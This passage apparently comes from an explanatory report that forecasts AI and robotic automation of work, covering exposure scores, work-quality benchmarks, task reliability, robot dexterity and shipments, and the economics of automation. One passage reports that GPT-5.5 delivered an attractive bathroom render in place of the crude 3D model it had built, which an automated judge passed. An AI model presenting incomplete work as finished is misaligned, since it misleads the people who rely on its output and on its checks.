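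Employment data allow a partial check. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), followed 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using a risk measure descended from the Oxford labels. Total employment grew in every country. It grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. So the ranking contained some information about where demand for labour would be weak, while a reader who had expected mass job losses would have been wrong about the direction. (Trade and changing tastes also affect which occupations grow, so automation need not explain the whole difference. The data also stop before language models reached offices.)

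### Exposure scores for language models

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made the best-known estimate for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human raters and GPT-4 marked an O\*NET task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time the task takes without loss of quality. By this standard, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

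This standard is much lower than the one behind Frey and Osborne's labels. A person still has to do a task that now takes half as long, so exposure can be 50% even if no machine can do any of the tasks alone. The ratings are also opinions about what a model could do, and raters didn't have to examine any finished work. Because the score counts tasks one by one, it omits how they depend on each other and which ones the employer is paying for. It also leaves out cost and adoption.

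### Having people judge the finished work

Researchers can now rely less on guesswork by giving AI systems real tasks and asking people who know the work to judge the output. The results of three such tests differ widely.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) tested the broadest range of tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They used GPT-4 to pick out O\*NET tasks in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote concrete versions of 6,648 of them. Five of 41 language models attempted each version. Workers with experience of such tasks then rated the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager might, giving more than 60,000 evaluations. They rated the answers good enough to use without edits (at least a 7) in 60% of cases, at least as good as an average worker's (at least an 8) in 49.7%, and better than an average worker's (a 9) in 27%.

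These averages include small and outdated models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate, still counting a 7 as success, rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

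Success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) and lowest in law (49.8%), but this doesn't show that mechanics' jobs are easier to automate than lawyers' jobs. The study left out purely physical tasks, so it tested only the part of a mechanic's job that a written answer could help with. In every field, answers were limited to 700 words and the prompt contained all the information the model needed, so the study didn't test whether a model could find a missing file or ask a colleague what the client meant.

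OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on producing the kinds of documents that professionals hand in. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and the top model in OpenAI's updated results scores roughly 74%.

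Most results for newer models come from an adapted version that ranks them against one another. On that version, Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual interpretation of these Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, Astra would win about 44% of its comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have rated lower simply because it did less work. The ranking doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

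The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the hardest of the three tests. It has 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, worth more than $140,000. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. It succeeds if human evaluators consider the result at least as good as the professional's and good enough for a paying client to accept.

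*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first at 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% (*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

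That is very fast, but better models don't account for all of it. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave each system up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI to criticise drafts until they improved. The center has since announced that the score doubles every three months. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't keep doubling, and two more doublings would take this one to 165%.

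The kinds of work AI does best also fit poorly with the 2013 bottlenecks. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next decades, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI does best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data gathering. It has more trouble with projects whose many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that has to look right from every side.

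GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons but completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects, so the use of different models doesn't explain the gap between 74% and 41%. Part of the difference comes from the content, because many of the index's projects involve 3D models, video and sound. The rest presumably comes from the size of the projects and the evaluators' standards. For example, a ring design with one ugly prong fails as a commission even if the rest is good.

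None of the three tests covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a digital profession from end to end. A test at Epoch AI, the research institute where they work, supports their view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the leader of the November ranking, real tasks from the institute's work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

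### Nine tasks out of ten

Even if all the tests came out well and a forecaster knew exactly which tasks a machine could do, the effect on employment would still be uncertain. For example, a clerk at an agency that lets flats might have ten tasks: writing the listing, answering enquiries, booking viewings, checking references, drafting the lease, taking the deposit, chasing rent, logging repairs, reporting to the landlord, and showing people round the flat. If software could do the first nine, the job's exposure would be 90%.

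Each letting takes four hours of a clerk's time, three at the desk and one at the flat, so by hours the exposure is only 75%. The agency arranges 120 lettings a week, which makes 480 hours of work, or twelve clerks at forty hours each. The number of clerks it needs is

clerks = lettings per week × hours per letting / 40.

Exposure limits how far the hours per letting can fall, though it doesn't appear in this formula. The agency decides how far they actually fall, and its customers' decisions determine how the number of lettings changes.

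| | Lettings per week | Clerk hours per letting | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 120 | 4 | 12 |
| Faster workers | 192 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Fewer workers | 120 | 1 | 3 |
| More workers | 600 | 1 | 15 |

In the "faster workers" row, the software drafts and the clerks check, which halves the desk time. The agency uses the saved time to take on 60% more flats with the same staff. In the "fewer workers" row, the clerks trust the software with all the desk work, the agency gains no new landlords, and nine clerks lose their jobs. In the last row, the agency cuts its fee so much that landlords who used to let their flats themselves become customers, and it hires more staff.

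In general, employment grows only if output grows by a larger factor than hours per unit shrink. Without the desk work, each letting takes a quarter of the time, so the agency must more than quadruple its business before it hires anyone. That would be hard in a town with a fixed number of flats. It would be easier for a service that most people have never been able to afford, such as having a solicitor read every contract they sign. How far the fee can fall depends on what the software costs to run.

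The remaining task also affects pay. Mertens and colleagues note that automation can raise or lower wages, depending on the expertise that the automated tasks required. If drafting leases was the skilled part of the clerk's job, automating it can lower the wage, because the agency can now hire anyone able to drive to viewings. But if the skill lies in judging at the viewing which tenants will cause trouble, the same software can raise the clerk's wage by leaving only the skilled work.

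There is some evidence that demand for freelancers is growing. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with the freelance platform Upwork in November 2026, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies have an interest in that result, and it doesn't show how much other freelance work disappeared.

Assuming that AI can do nine out of ten tasks is generous for most jobs. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, says the new models are almost as good as human experts at most intellectual computer tasks, but that in most actual jobs using a computer is "just one task among many".

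### Reliability over a whole job

The "fewer workers" row assumed that the clerks could leave the desk work alone. Suppose that the software gets each of the nine tasks right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a letting goes wrong if any one task does. The chance of a clean letting is then

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63.

At 120 lettings a week, about 44 would contain a mistake. To get 95% of lettings right, the software would need to succeed at each task about 99.4% of the time. The best models in the MIT study reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five minutes, and an answer only had to be just good enough to pass.

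This calculation's weak point is that it assumes errors on different tasks are independent. If the software fails only on unusual cases, such as a tenant with no credit history, and fails at every task in those cases, all the mistakes are in the same 5% of lettings. The agency would then have six bad lettings a week instead of 44.

Measurements also suggest that multiplying success rates can underestimate how well models do on long tasks. If every hour of a task carried the same independent risk of failure, a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of ten-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope that implies about 53%. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall with project length. Perhaps models can notice and fix early mistakes in long tasks. It may also matter that the MIT prompts supplied all the necessary information, since a person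 might spend much of those ten hours finding it.

At the letting agency, though, some errors carry over from one task to the next. A wrong name in the reference check goes into the lease, and from there into the deposit paperwork. The usual remedy is to have a clerk check the work. If the clerk catches nine out of ten mistakes, each task comes out right 99.5% of the time, and the share of lettings with no errors rises to about 96%. But checking takes up the clerk's time, so the agency is closer to the row with 2.5 hours per letting than to the row with one hour.

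An AI that could check another AI's work would be worth a great deal of money. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on the overall success rate of older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while humans passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured block. To notice the mismatch, a checker has to open the 3D file in the right program, and current AI agents are bad at operating such programs.

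## Forecasting robots: skill, hardware and production

In all the tests described so far, the AI received files and delivered files. Much paid work is physical, such as stocking shelves, wiring houses or folding shirts, and progress on office tasks is a poor guide to when machines will do it. Someone has to build, ship and repair every robot, and robots have to touch things, which self-driving cars mostly avoid.

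A forecast for physical work has to cover four things. Control software turns what the robot senses into movements. Training data teach the software which movements work. The body has to grip, feel, hold a charge and last for years. Factories have to produce enough bodies to matter. These combine as follows:

useful hours per year = robots in service × hours each robot runs × share of those hours in which it does the job properly.

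Factory output and durability determine how many robots are in service. Batteries limit their running hours. A robot that charges for one hour after every two hours of work can run for at most sixteen hours a day. Software, data and hands determine how often robots do the job properly. To take invented figures, suppose that 100,000 robots each run for 4,000 hours a year but do the job properly only 5% of the time. They deliver 20 million useful hours, the same as 5,000 robots that run for as long and always get it right. A shipment count alone is therefore a poor measure of how much work robots do, and so is a laboratory result.

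### Why robot hands may take a long time

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning only briefly. His observation suggests that how easy a task is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for robots, but it doesn't predict when robots will master a particular skill. Robots have since become very good at running, while their hands have improved much less.

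Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, puts the shortage of robot training data at about 100,000 years. That is how long a person would need to read the text that language models learned from, and robots have no comparable dataset, as van der Hoeven explains in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*. According to The Robot Report, Goldberg expects the gap to keep robots from gaining real-world skills as fast as chatbots gained fluency. This forecast is about relative speed, so robots could progress much more slowly than chatbots did and still gain those skills within a decade.

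The gap of 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. The data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in 2025, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is about one hour for every 8,800 in the gap. If Scale AI doubled its yearly collection every year, its total would pass 877 million hours in 2038, or in 2033 if it tripled its collection every year.

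These dates are only as reliable as the assumption that an hour of reading equals an hour of robot practice, and nobody knows the true ratio. A better learning method might need much less data, since people learn to fold clothes with far less than 100,000 years of experience. Robots might also need more data, because recordings made with one kind of hand may be of little use to a robot with a different kind.

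Goldberg's own remedy is conventional engineering. A robot that engineers have programmed for one narrow job can earn money now and collect data while it works. The arithmetic gives this some support: 50,000 robots that each recorded 2,000 useful hours a year would close the gap in about nine years, and 500,000 would do it in less than one. (Goldberg has a stake in this approach through Ambi Robotics, which sells robots for warehouses.)

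In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argues that humanoid robots won't become dexterous through more of the data that companies now collect. Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. He points out that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all owe part of their success to how engineers prepared the data. For example, they cut sound into short frames and frequency bands, and text into word fragments. These methods grew out of older technologies for sending speech, pictures and writing to other people. No such technology exists for touch, which nobody can yet properly record, store or replay.

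Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University to show how much people depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly a thousand of them in each fingertip, and robot hands have nothing close to this.

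Brooks concludes that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that humanoids will be able to take over people's manual jobs at a lower price within decades.

Brooks's argument is stronger on what robots lack than on how long they will lack it. Three successes that relied on careful preparation of the data don't prove that a fourth will need it, and Brooks admits that the success of language models surprised him. The woman in the video eventually lit the match. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so the experiment doesn't show what a robot could do by sight alone. But it suggests that poor touch may slow a robot down without making it useless, and a slow robot can be worth having if it works at night. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current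 company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

Brooks's evidence about robot hardware is harder to dismiss, because more training data cannot stop a finger from wearing out. Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. The German supplier Schunk sells more than a thousand versions. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has had the strength, robustness and working life that industry needs.

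Falls are a problem too. Today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, and they still fall sometimes. Brooks has felt safe standing within centimetres of half-sized ones, but doesn't consider full-sized ones safe to be near. A fall releases energy in proportion to mass times height. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has about eight times the mass, so its fall releases about sixteen times the energy. A household robot can't be small enough to avoid this if it has to reach upper shelves.

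### What could shorten the wait

Optimists expect one general model to replace many specialized robot programs, as happened with language software. A general robot model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink", and produces movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about a hundred homes, it did nearly as well as a version that had also trained in the test home. The company ran these tests itself, on simple chores, and they don't show that the robot works as fast or as carefully as a person. The result is still relevant to the data gap, because a hundred homes is a small number.

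Such models learn largely from demonstrations. A person steers a robot hundreds of times through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, says robots can now handle towels this way, even though a towel can crumple in countless ways. He says the method leaves out forces at the wrist, fine control of individual fingers and the sense of touch, and he estimates its precision at one to three centimetres. That is enough for towels and T-shirts, which a robot can pinch, lift and spread while monitoring its grip through a camera. Because folding T-shirts is the kind of chore that suits the method best, a robot's success at it is weak evidence that it will soon do up buttons.

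Learning from video could shorten the wait for skilled robots the most. To collect training data, Tesla has switched from steering its Optimus robot to recording workers, who wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Figure, another humanoid maker, also plans to train on first-person video of people. If this works, the data gap would shrink greatly, because people use their hands all day and cameras are cheap. But if Brooks is right about touch, the companies will collect millions of hours of video that lack the touch data robots need.

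Developers should be able to settle this disagreement by training one robot on video alone and another on the same amount of data with touch, then having both light a match or fasten a button. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a device that could supply the data with touch. A person puts a hand into a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away from it, and handles objects with the robot's fingers. Sensors on those fingers record the contact while the person feels the forces at the joints.

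Simulation has probably helped robots walk and run more than it has helped them handle objects so far. Developers commonly train walking and running in a simulator, where falls don't damage the robot. Stiff legs on hard ground are fairly easy to simulate, much easier than cloth sliding between soft fingers. The race results below are consistent with simulation working well for running, though better motors probably contributed too.

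AI could also speed up robot engineering by writing control code and proposing designs for hands. The evidence for this is indirect. A robot hand's design spans many interdependent files, and AI systems had trouble with such projects on the Remote Labor Index. Even with a perfect design, someone would have to run the hand for months to find out whether it lasts.

### Robots shipped and work done by late 2026

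Nobody has an exact count of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three estimates, and the highest covers only Chinese companies.

| Who counted | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, worldwide | 19,100 | about 60,000 |
| Counterpoint Research, worldwide | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |
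| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 | none given |

The forecasts for the year come from WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counts as a humanoid. Both worldwide counts show that shipments almost quadrupled in a year and that two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the robots.

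Financial analysts had expected far fewer. Early in 2026, the bank UBS forecast demand for 30,000 humanoids that year, or 40,000 in its most optimistic case (From the Trenches World Report, *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors*, 2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, 2026). If these banks can be wrong by nearly half within a year, their forecasts for the 2030s need wide margins of error.

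The UBS analysts also predicted that, whatever the total output, only a small proportion of the robots would do simple tasks autonomously in 2026, outside entertainment and robot training. High shipments don't refute this, because robots can sell well without being able to do a job. Some buyers want a robot to dance at a shop opening, and others want one for research or for producing training data.

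The market researchers differ on what buyers use the robots for. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, performance, data production and research as the main sources of demand over the next five years, which implies that they haven't yet. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that greet customers or perform for them. Neither claim shows how many robots do regular paid work, how often they succeed, or how many hours they run.

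The counts do set a ceiling on the effect on jobs. UBS counted about 18,600 humanoids shipped in 2025. Adding Counterpoint's 22,000 for the first half of 2026 gives roughly 40,000 robots. If every one of them were as productive as a full-time worker, they could do the work of 40,000 people, or of 120,000 if they worked three shifts a day. Even the higher figure is tiny in a world with billions of workers, and the true effect must be far smaller. (Older kinds of robot, such as the arms that weld cars, are not in these counts.)

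Remote operation makes it even harder to judge what the robots can do. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For chores that NEO hadn't learned, 1X offered to have an employee steer it remotely. The customer may get a clean kitchen whether or not an employee is steering, so a forecaster who counts robots in homes should also ask what share of their working hours involves a human operator. Companies could easily publish this figure, which would be more useful to forecasters than another video.

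### Laundry, wiring and the 5 km race

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about several physical tasks, and enough has happened since to check the forecasts for running, laundry and wiring. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives medians of 11.8 years for running and 5.6 years for laundry, counted from mid-2016 and based on only about 30 answers each. The wiring forecast comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

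| Task | Even chance by | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race through city streets, with a two-legged robot | early 2028 | Yes, as a capability |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | early 2022 | Not shown |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home from a one-sentence instruction, without more human input | 2040 | No |

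The running milestone went from remote to feasible within about a year. *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that 21 humanoids started a half marathon in Beijing in April 2025 and six finished. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the race. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), published by the state-run China Today, reports that more than 100 teams took part in the race on 19 April 2026. A robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds without remote control. The human world record, held by Jacob Kiplimo, is 57 minutes 20 seconds.

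Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots ran autonomously and people steered the others. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19 under remote control but didn't win because the scoring favoured autonomy. Autonomy matters here because the survey question is about what AI can do. Two more autonomous Honor robots finished in about 51 and 53 minutes, so the winning time wasn't a fluke.

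The survey question was about 5 km, but the race covered 21.1 km. At the winner's average pace of 2 minutes and 23 seconds per kilometre, 5 km would take 11 minutes and 57 seconds, which is faster than the road record of 12:49 set by the Ethiopian runner Berihu Aregawi in 2021. A Tiangong robot also ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) in Global Times, another Chinese state outlet.

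The milestone literally describes a 5 km race against the fastest people, which the half marathon was not. But the survey's standard is only that the task be feasible for a leading laboratory, and Honor's robot clearly meets it. A race course may be easier than a street full of traffic, but this seems a weak objection because organisers close the roads for human runners too.

One robot fell at the line and another ran into a barrier. The milestone requires only one winner, so these failures don't affect it, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to use such robots to deliver parcels.

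Whether robots can match a shop employee at folding laundry depends on speed and variety. Robots can fold towels and T-shirts, but a shop employee also folds whatever customers leave on the table. One of Holson's proposed tests for humanoids is to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and to fasten at least one button. Folding laundry may already be feasible in the survey's sense, but showing this would require a blind test like the one proposed earlier for household laundry, with shop employees as the standard.

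House wiring requires most of the abilities that today's robots lack, and none of the results above comes close to it. An electrician pulls cable through narrow spaces, strips it without nicking the copper, and tightens screws by feel. A robot would also have to plan the whole installation and finish it without asking for help.

The 2016 respondents expected robots to reach the laundry milestone about six years before the race milestone. Robots met the race standard about two years earlier than forecast, but the forecast date for laundry passed almost five years ago without a convincing test. Respondents apparently underestimated how quickly robots' running would improve and overestimated progress in manual skills. Later forecasts moved partway towards this view. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the race forecast fell by about three and a half years among respondents who named years, while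 the forecasts for laundry and assembling LEGO sets hardly changed.

### From 18,600 robots to ten million a year

Even a skilled robot has little effect on work until factories make it in large numbers. Ten million a year is a useful target for a calculation. If S is the number shipped in the starting year and g is the yearly growth rate, the number of years n until output reaches ten million is

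n = ln(10,000,000 / S) / ln(1 + g).

The latest full-year count is UBS's 18,600 for 2025. It became public through a website that reposts other people's material, but Counterpoint's figures are consistent with it. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 robots in 2026, "up 2.1 times" on 2025, which implies between 16,000 and 24,000 for 2025, depending on how one reads the phrase. For comparison, the table also starts from the 2026 forecast.

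| Starting point | Yearly growth | Years to ten million | First calendar year above ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,600 in 2025 | 100% (doubling) | 9.1 | 2035 |
| 18,600 in 2025 | 40% | 18.7 | 2044 |
| 50,000 in 2026 (forecast) | 100% (doubling) | 7.6 | 2034 |
| 50,000 in 2026 (forecast) | 40% | 15.7 | 2042 |

The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting count. The highest estimate for early 2026 is 1.6 times the lowest, which shifts the date by less than a year if output doubles every year and by 1.3 years if it grows by 40% a year. Switching between these two growth rates shifts the date by eight or nine years.

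At 40% growth, factories would have made 26,000 robots in 2026, and they had probably made most of that number by June. The slower path is therefore plausible only if growth falls sharply after 2026, which may happen once everyone who wants a robot for research or shows has one. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million shipments by 2030. That implies growth of about 70% a year from 60,000 in 2026, and output would pass ten million in 2036 if that rate continued.

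Factories may not be the main constraint. Tesla plans a production line for a million Optimus robots a year, with production due to start at the end of 2026, according to the UBS note. Ten such lines would reach the target at full capacity, but planned capacity may not become actual output, and Tesla would need to sell a million robots a year to keep even one line fully used.

If production doubles every year, each year's output is slightly larger than that of all previous years combined, so more than half of the robots ever made would always be less than a year old. Companies would have to order millions of robots before anyone knew whether the hands last three years. If the hands wear out sooner, factories would have to make replacements as well as new robots. For example, if a body lasted five years and a hand only one (invented figures), making ten million two-handed robots a year would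 sustain a fleet of 50 million, which would wear out 100 million hands every year.

For sales to reach ten million robots a year, most buyers would have to want the robots for work, because research laboratories and stage shows won't buy that many. The production forecast therefore depends on the forecast for hands, and anyone who expects ten million robots in 2035 should also expect useful hands several years earlier. The resolution criteria also need to define the product, because Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid robots" fifteen years from now but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

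## When automation becomes cheaper than labour

A company that can buy a capable robot or program still has to decide whether it is worth the money. Over a year, automating a task pays if

wages saved + gains in quality or output > development + equipment + running + supervision + errors.

- **Wages saved** are the pay and payroll costs for hours the firm no longer needs. Freed hours count only if the firm can cut them or put them to other use.
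- **Gains in quality or output** include fewer mistakes than people make, or an extra shift at night.
- **Development** is the cost of building or adapting the system and keeping it up to date. The firm spreads the initial cost over the years the system lasts.
- **Equipment** means cameras, computers or robot bodies, also spread over their life.
- **Running** costs are electricity, computing and fees per use.
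- **Supervision** is the pay of anyone who checks, corrects or steers the machine.
- **Errors** are the cost of mistakes beyond those that people would have made.

Suppose a laundry wants to use cameras to check hotel sheets for stains, a job that now takes one worker per production line. If the system costs $500,000 to develop and lasts five years, the development cost is $100,000 a year, ignoring interest. These figures are invented.

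| Per year | Each line | Small laundry, 2 lines | Large laundry, 20 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $40,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Gains in quality | $2,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Development | shared | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Equipment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Running | $1,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Supervision | $8,000 | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| Errors | $3,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
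| **Result** | $26,000 before development | loss of $48,000 | profit of $420,000 |

Both laundries would use the same cameras to replace workers on the same wage, but only the large one should buy them. Development costs $100,000 and each line contributes $26,000 towards it, so a laundry needs about 3.8 lines to break even. If each line lost money before development costs, no laundry would be large enough to profit. If a supplier developed the system once and shared the cost among a hundred laundries, even the small one would profit.

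### Why only 23% of vision work was worth automating

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made this comparison for computer vision across the American economy. They identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects. For each task, they asked people familiar with the work how accurate an automated replacement would have to be, and estimated the cost of the data and computing needed to reach that accuracy. They added engineering costs and compared the total with five years of labour costs in firms of different sizes.

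Only 23% of the pay for vision tasks goes to work that firms would have found worthwhile to automate. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, so the work worth automating makes up about 0.4% of all pay in those businesses. Quoting the result as "23% of wages" would overstate it about sixtyfold.

The study gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6% of their work, so a camera could save the bakery roughly $14,000 a year. The study estimates that a vision system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, that equals about $630,000 a year. A firm would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover this cost, or around 150 if payroll costs are included. The bakery might not even save the $14,000,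 because the checks amount to less than a third of one job, which is too little to let the owner employ one fewer baker.

The engineering estimate is a weak point because it comes from a single case study, of a project that predicted time series rather than analysing images. Svanberg and colleagues therefore varied their assumptions. Changing any one cost, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, raised the share to at most 33%. In a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached 49%.

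It is also unclear how much cost estimates improve predictions of what happens to workers. In US data for 2010–2020, the study's measures of exposure and cost together explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk, compared with 10.7% for the measure by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, which does not include costs.

The 23% figure is for systems that each firm had to build for itself, at 2022 wages and 2023 computing prices. General-purpose models that accept photographs have since cut the largest cost, development. A baker can photograph a tray of berries and ask whether any have gone mouldy, without paying anyone to train a model. Cheaper computing alone would have made little difference, because by the study's formula the bakery's system would have used only about $240 of computing a year. But a general-purpose model needs far more computing per image than a small specialised one, so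 its users avoid a large development cost but pay more to run it, which makes the price of each use more important.

Svanberg and colleagues found that even a $1,000 system would cost more than it saved on some tasks in small firms, where wages are low and each task is a small part of the job, so people would keep doing those tasks.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, models firms that can also automate part of a task. It estimates that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation. The earlier estimate of 23% came from a different model, so the lower figure doesn't show that automation became less attractive. Raising accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy,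 so a firm may do best to automate the easy cases and permanently leave the rest to people. The 11% share rises sharply if all firms use one shared service, for the same reason that the small laundry in the example could profit from a shared system.

### Price per token and price per completed task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. How fast AI is getting cheaper depends on whether one measures the price of tokens or of finished work, and on which buyers' purchases one tracks.

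Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked AI models' list prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and adjusted them for the models' benchmark scores. At constant quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error of 10% to 59%. Sellers hardly cut the prices of existing models. Buyers got more for their money because better models came out at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. All of the estimated fall happened in 2025, and the quality-adjusted price was roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026.

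Zhu's data do not establish either a fall or a rise for completed tasks, and the current version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result. That result relied on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months.

Epoch AI's report *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen much faster, by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes an example from the report. In January 2025, an OpenAI model cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. By mid-2026, a newer model did about as well for $0.0004 per question.

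These figures are compatible with Zhu's because the two measure different things. Epoch AI finds the lowest cost of reaching a given score, across models and reasoning lengths, while Zhu's main index covers the whole market. A firm with one fixed task, such as reading invoices, can keep switching to the cheapest adequate model, so its costs may follow Epoch AI's trend more closely.

Even this firm shouldn't expect costs to fall thirteenfold every year. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Epoch AI's data, the cost of a new capability falls by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% after two years. Those rates equal a fall of about 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold later. Someone who applies the average rate to a two-year-old capability will predict break-even too early.

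Firms that always buy the newest model face rising costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running frontier models on the same tests rose three- to eighteenfold. Frontier models are larger and use more tokens to reason. Harder tasks also often require more steps, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*.

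If a person checks every attempt and the model retries the failures, the average cost is

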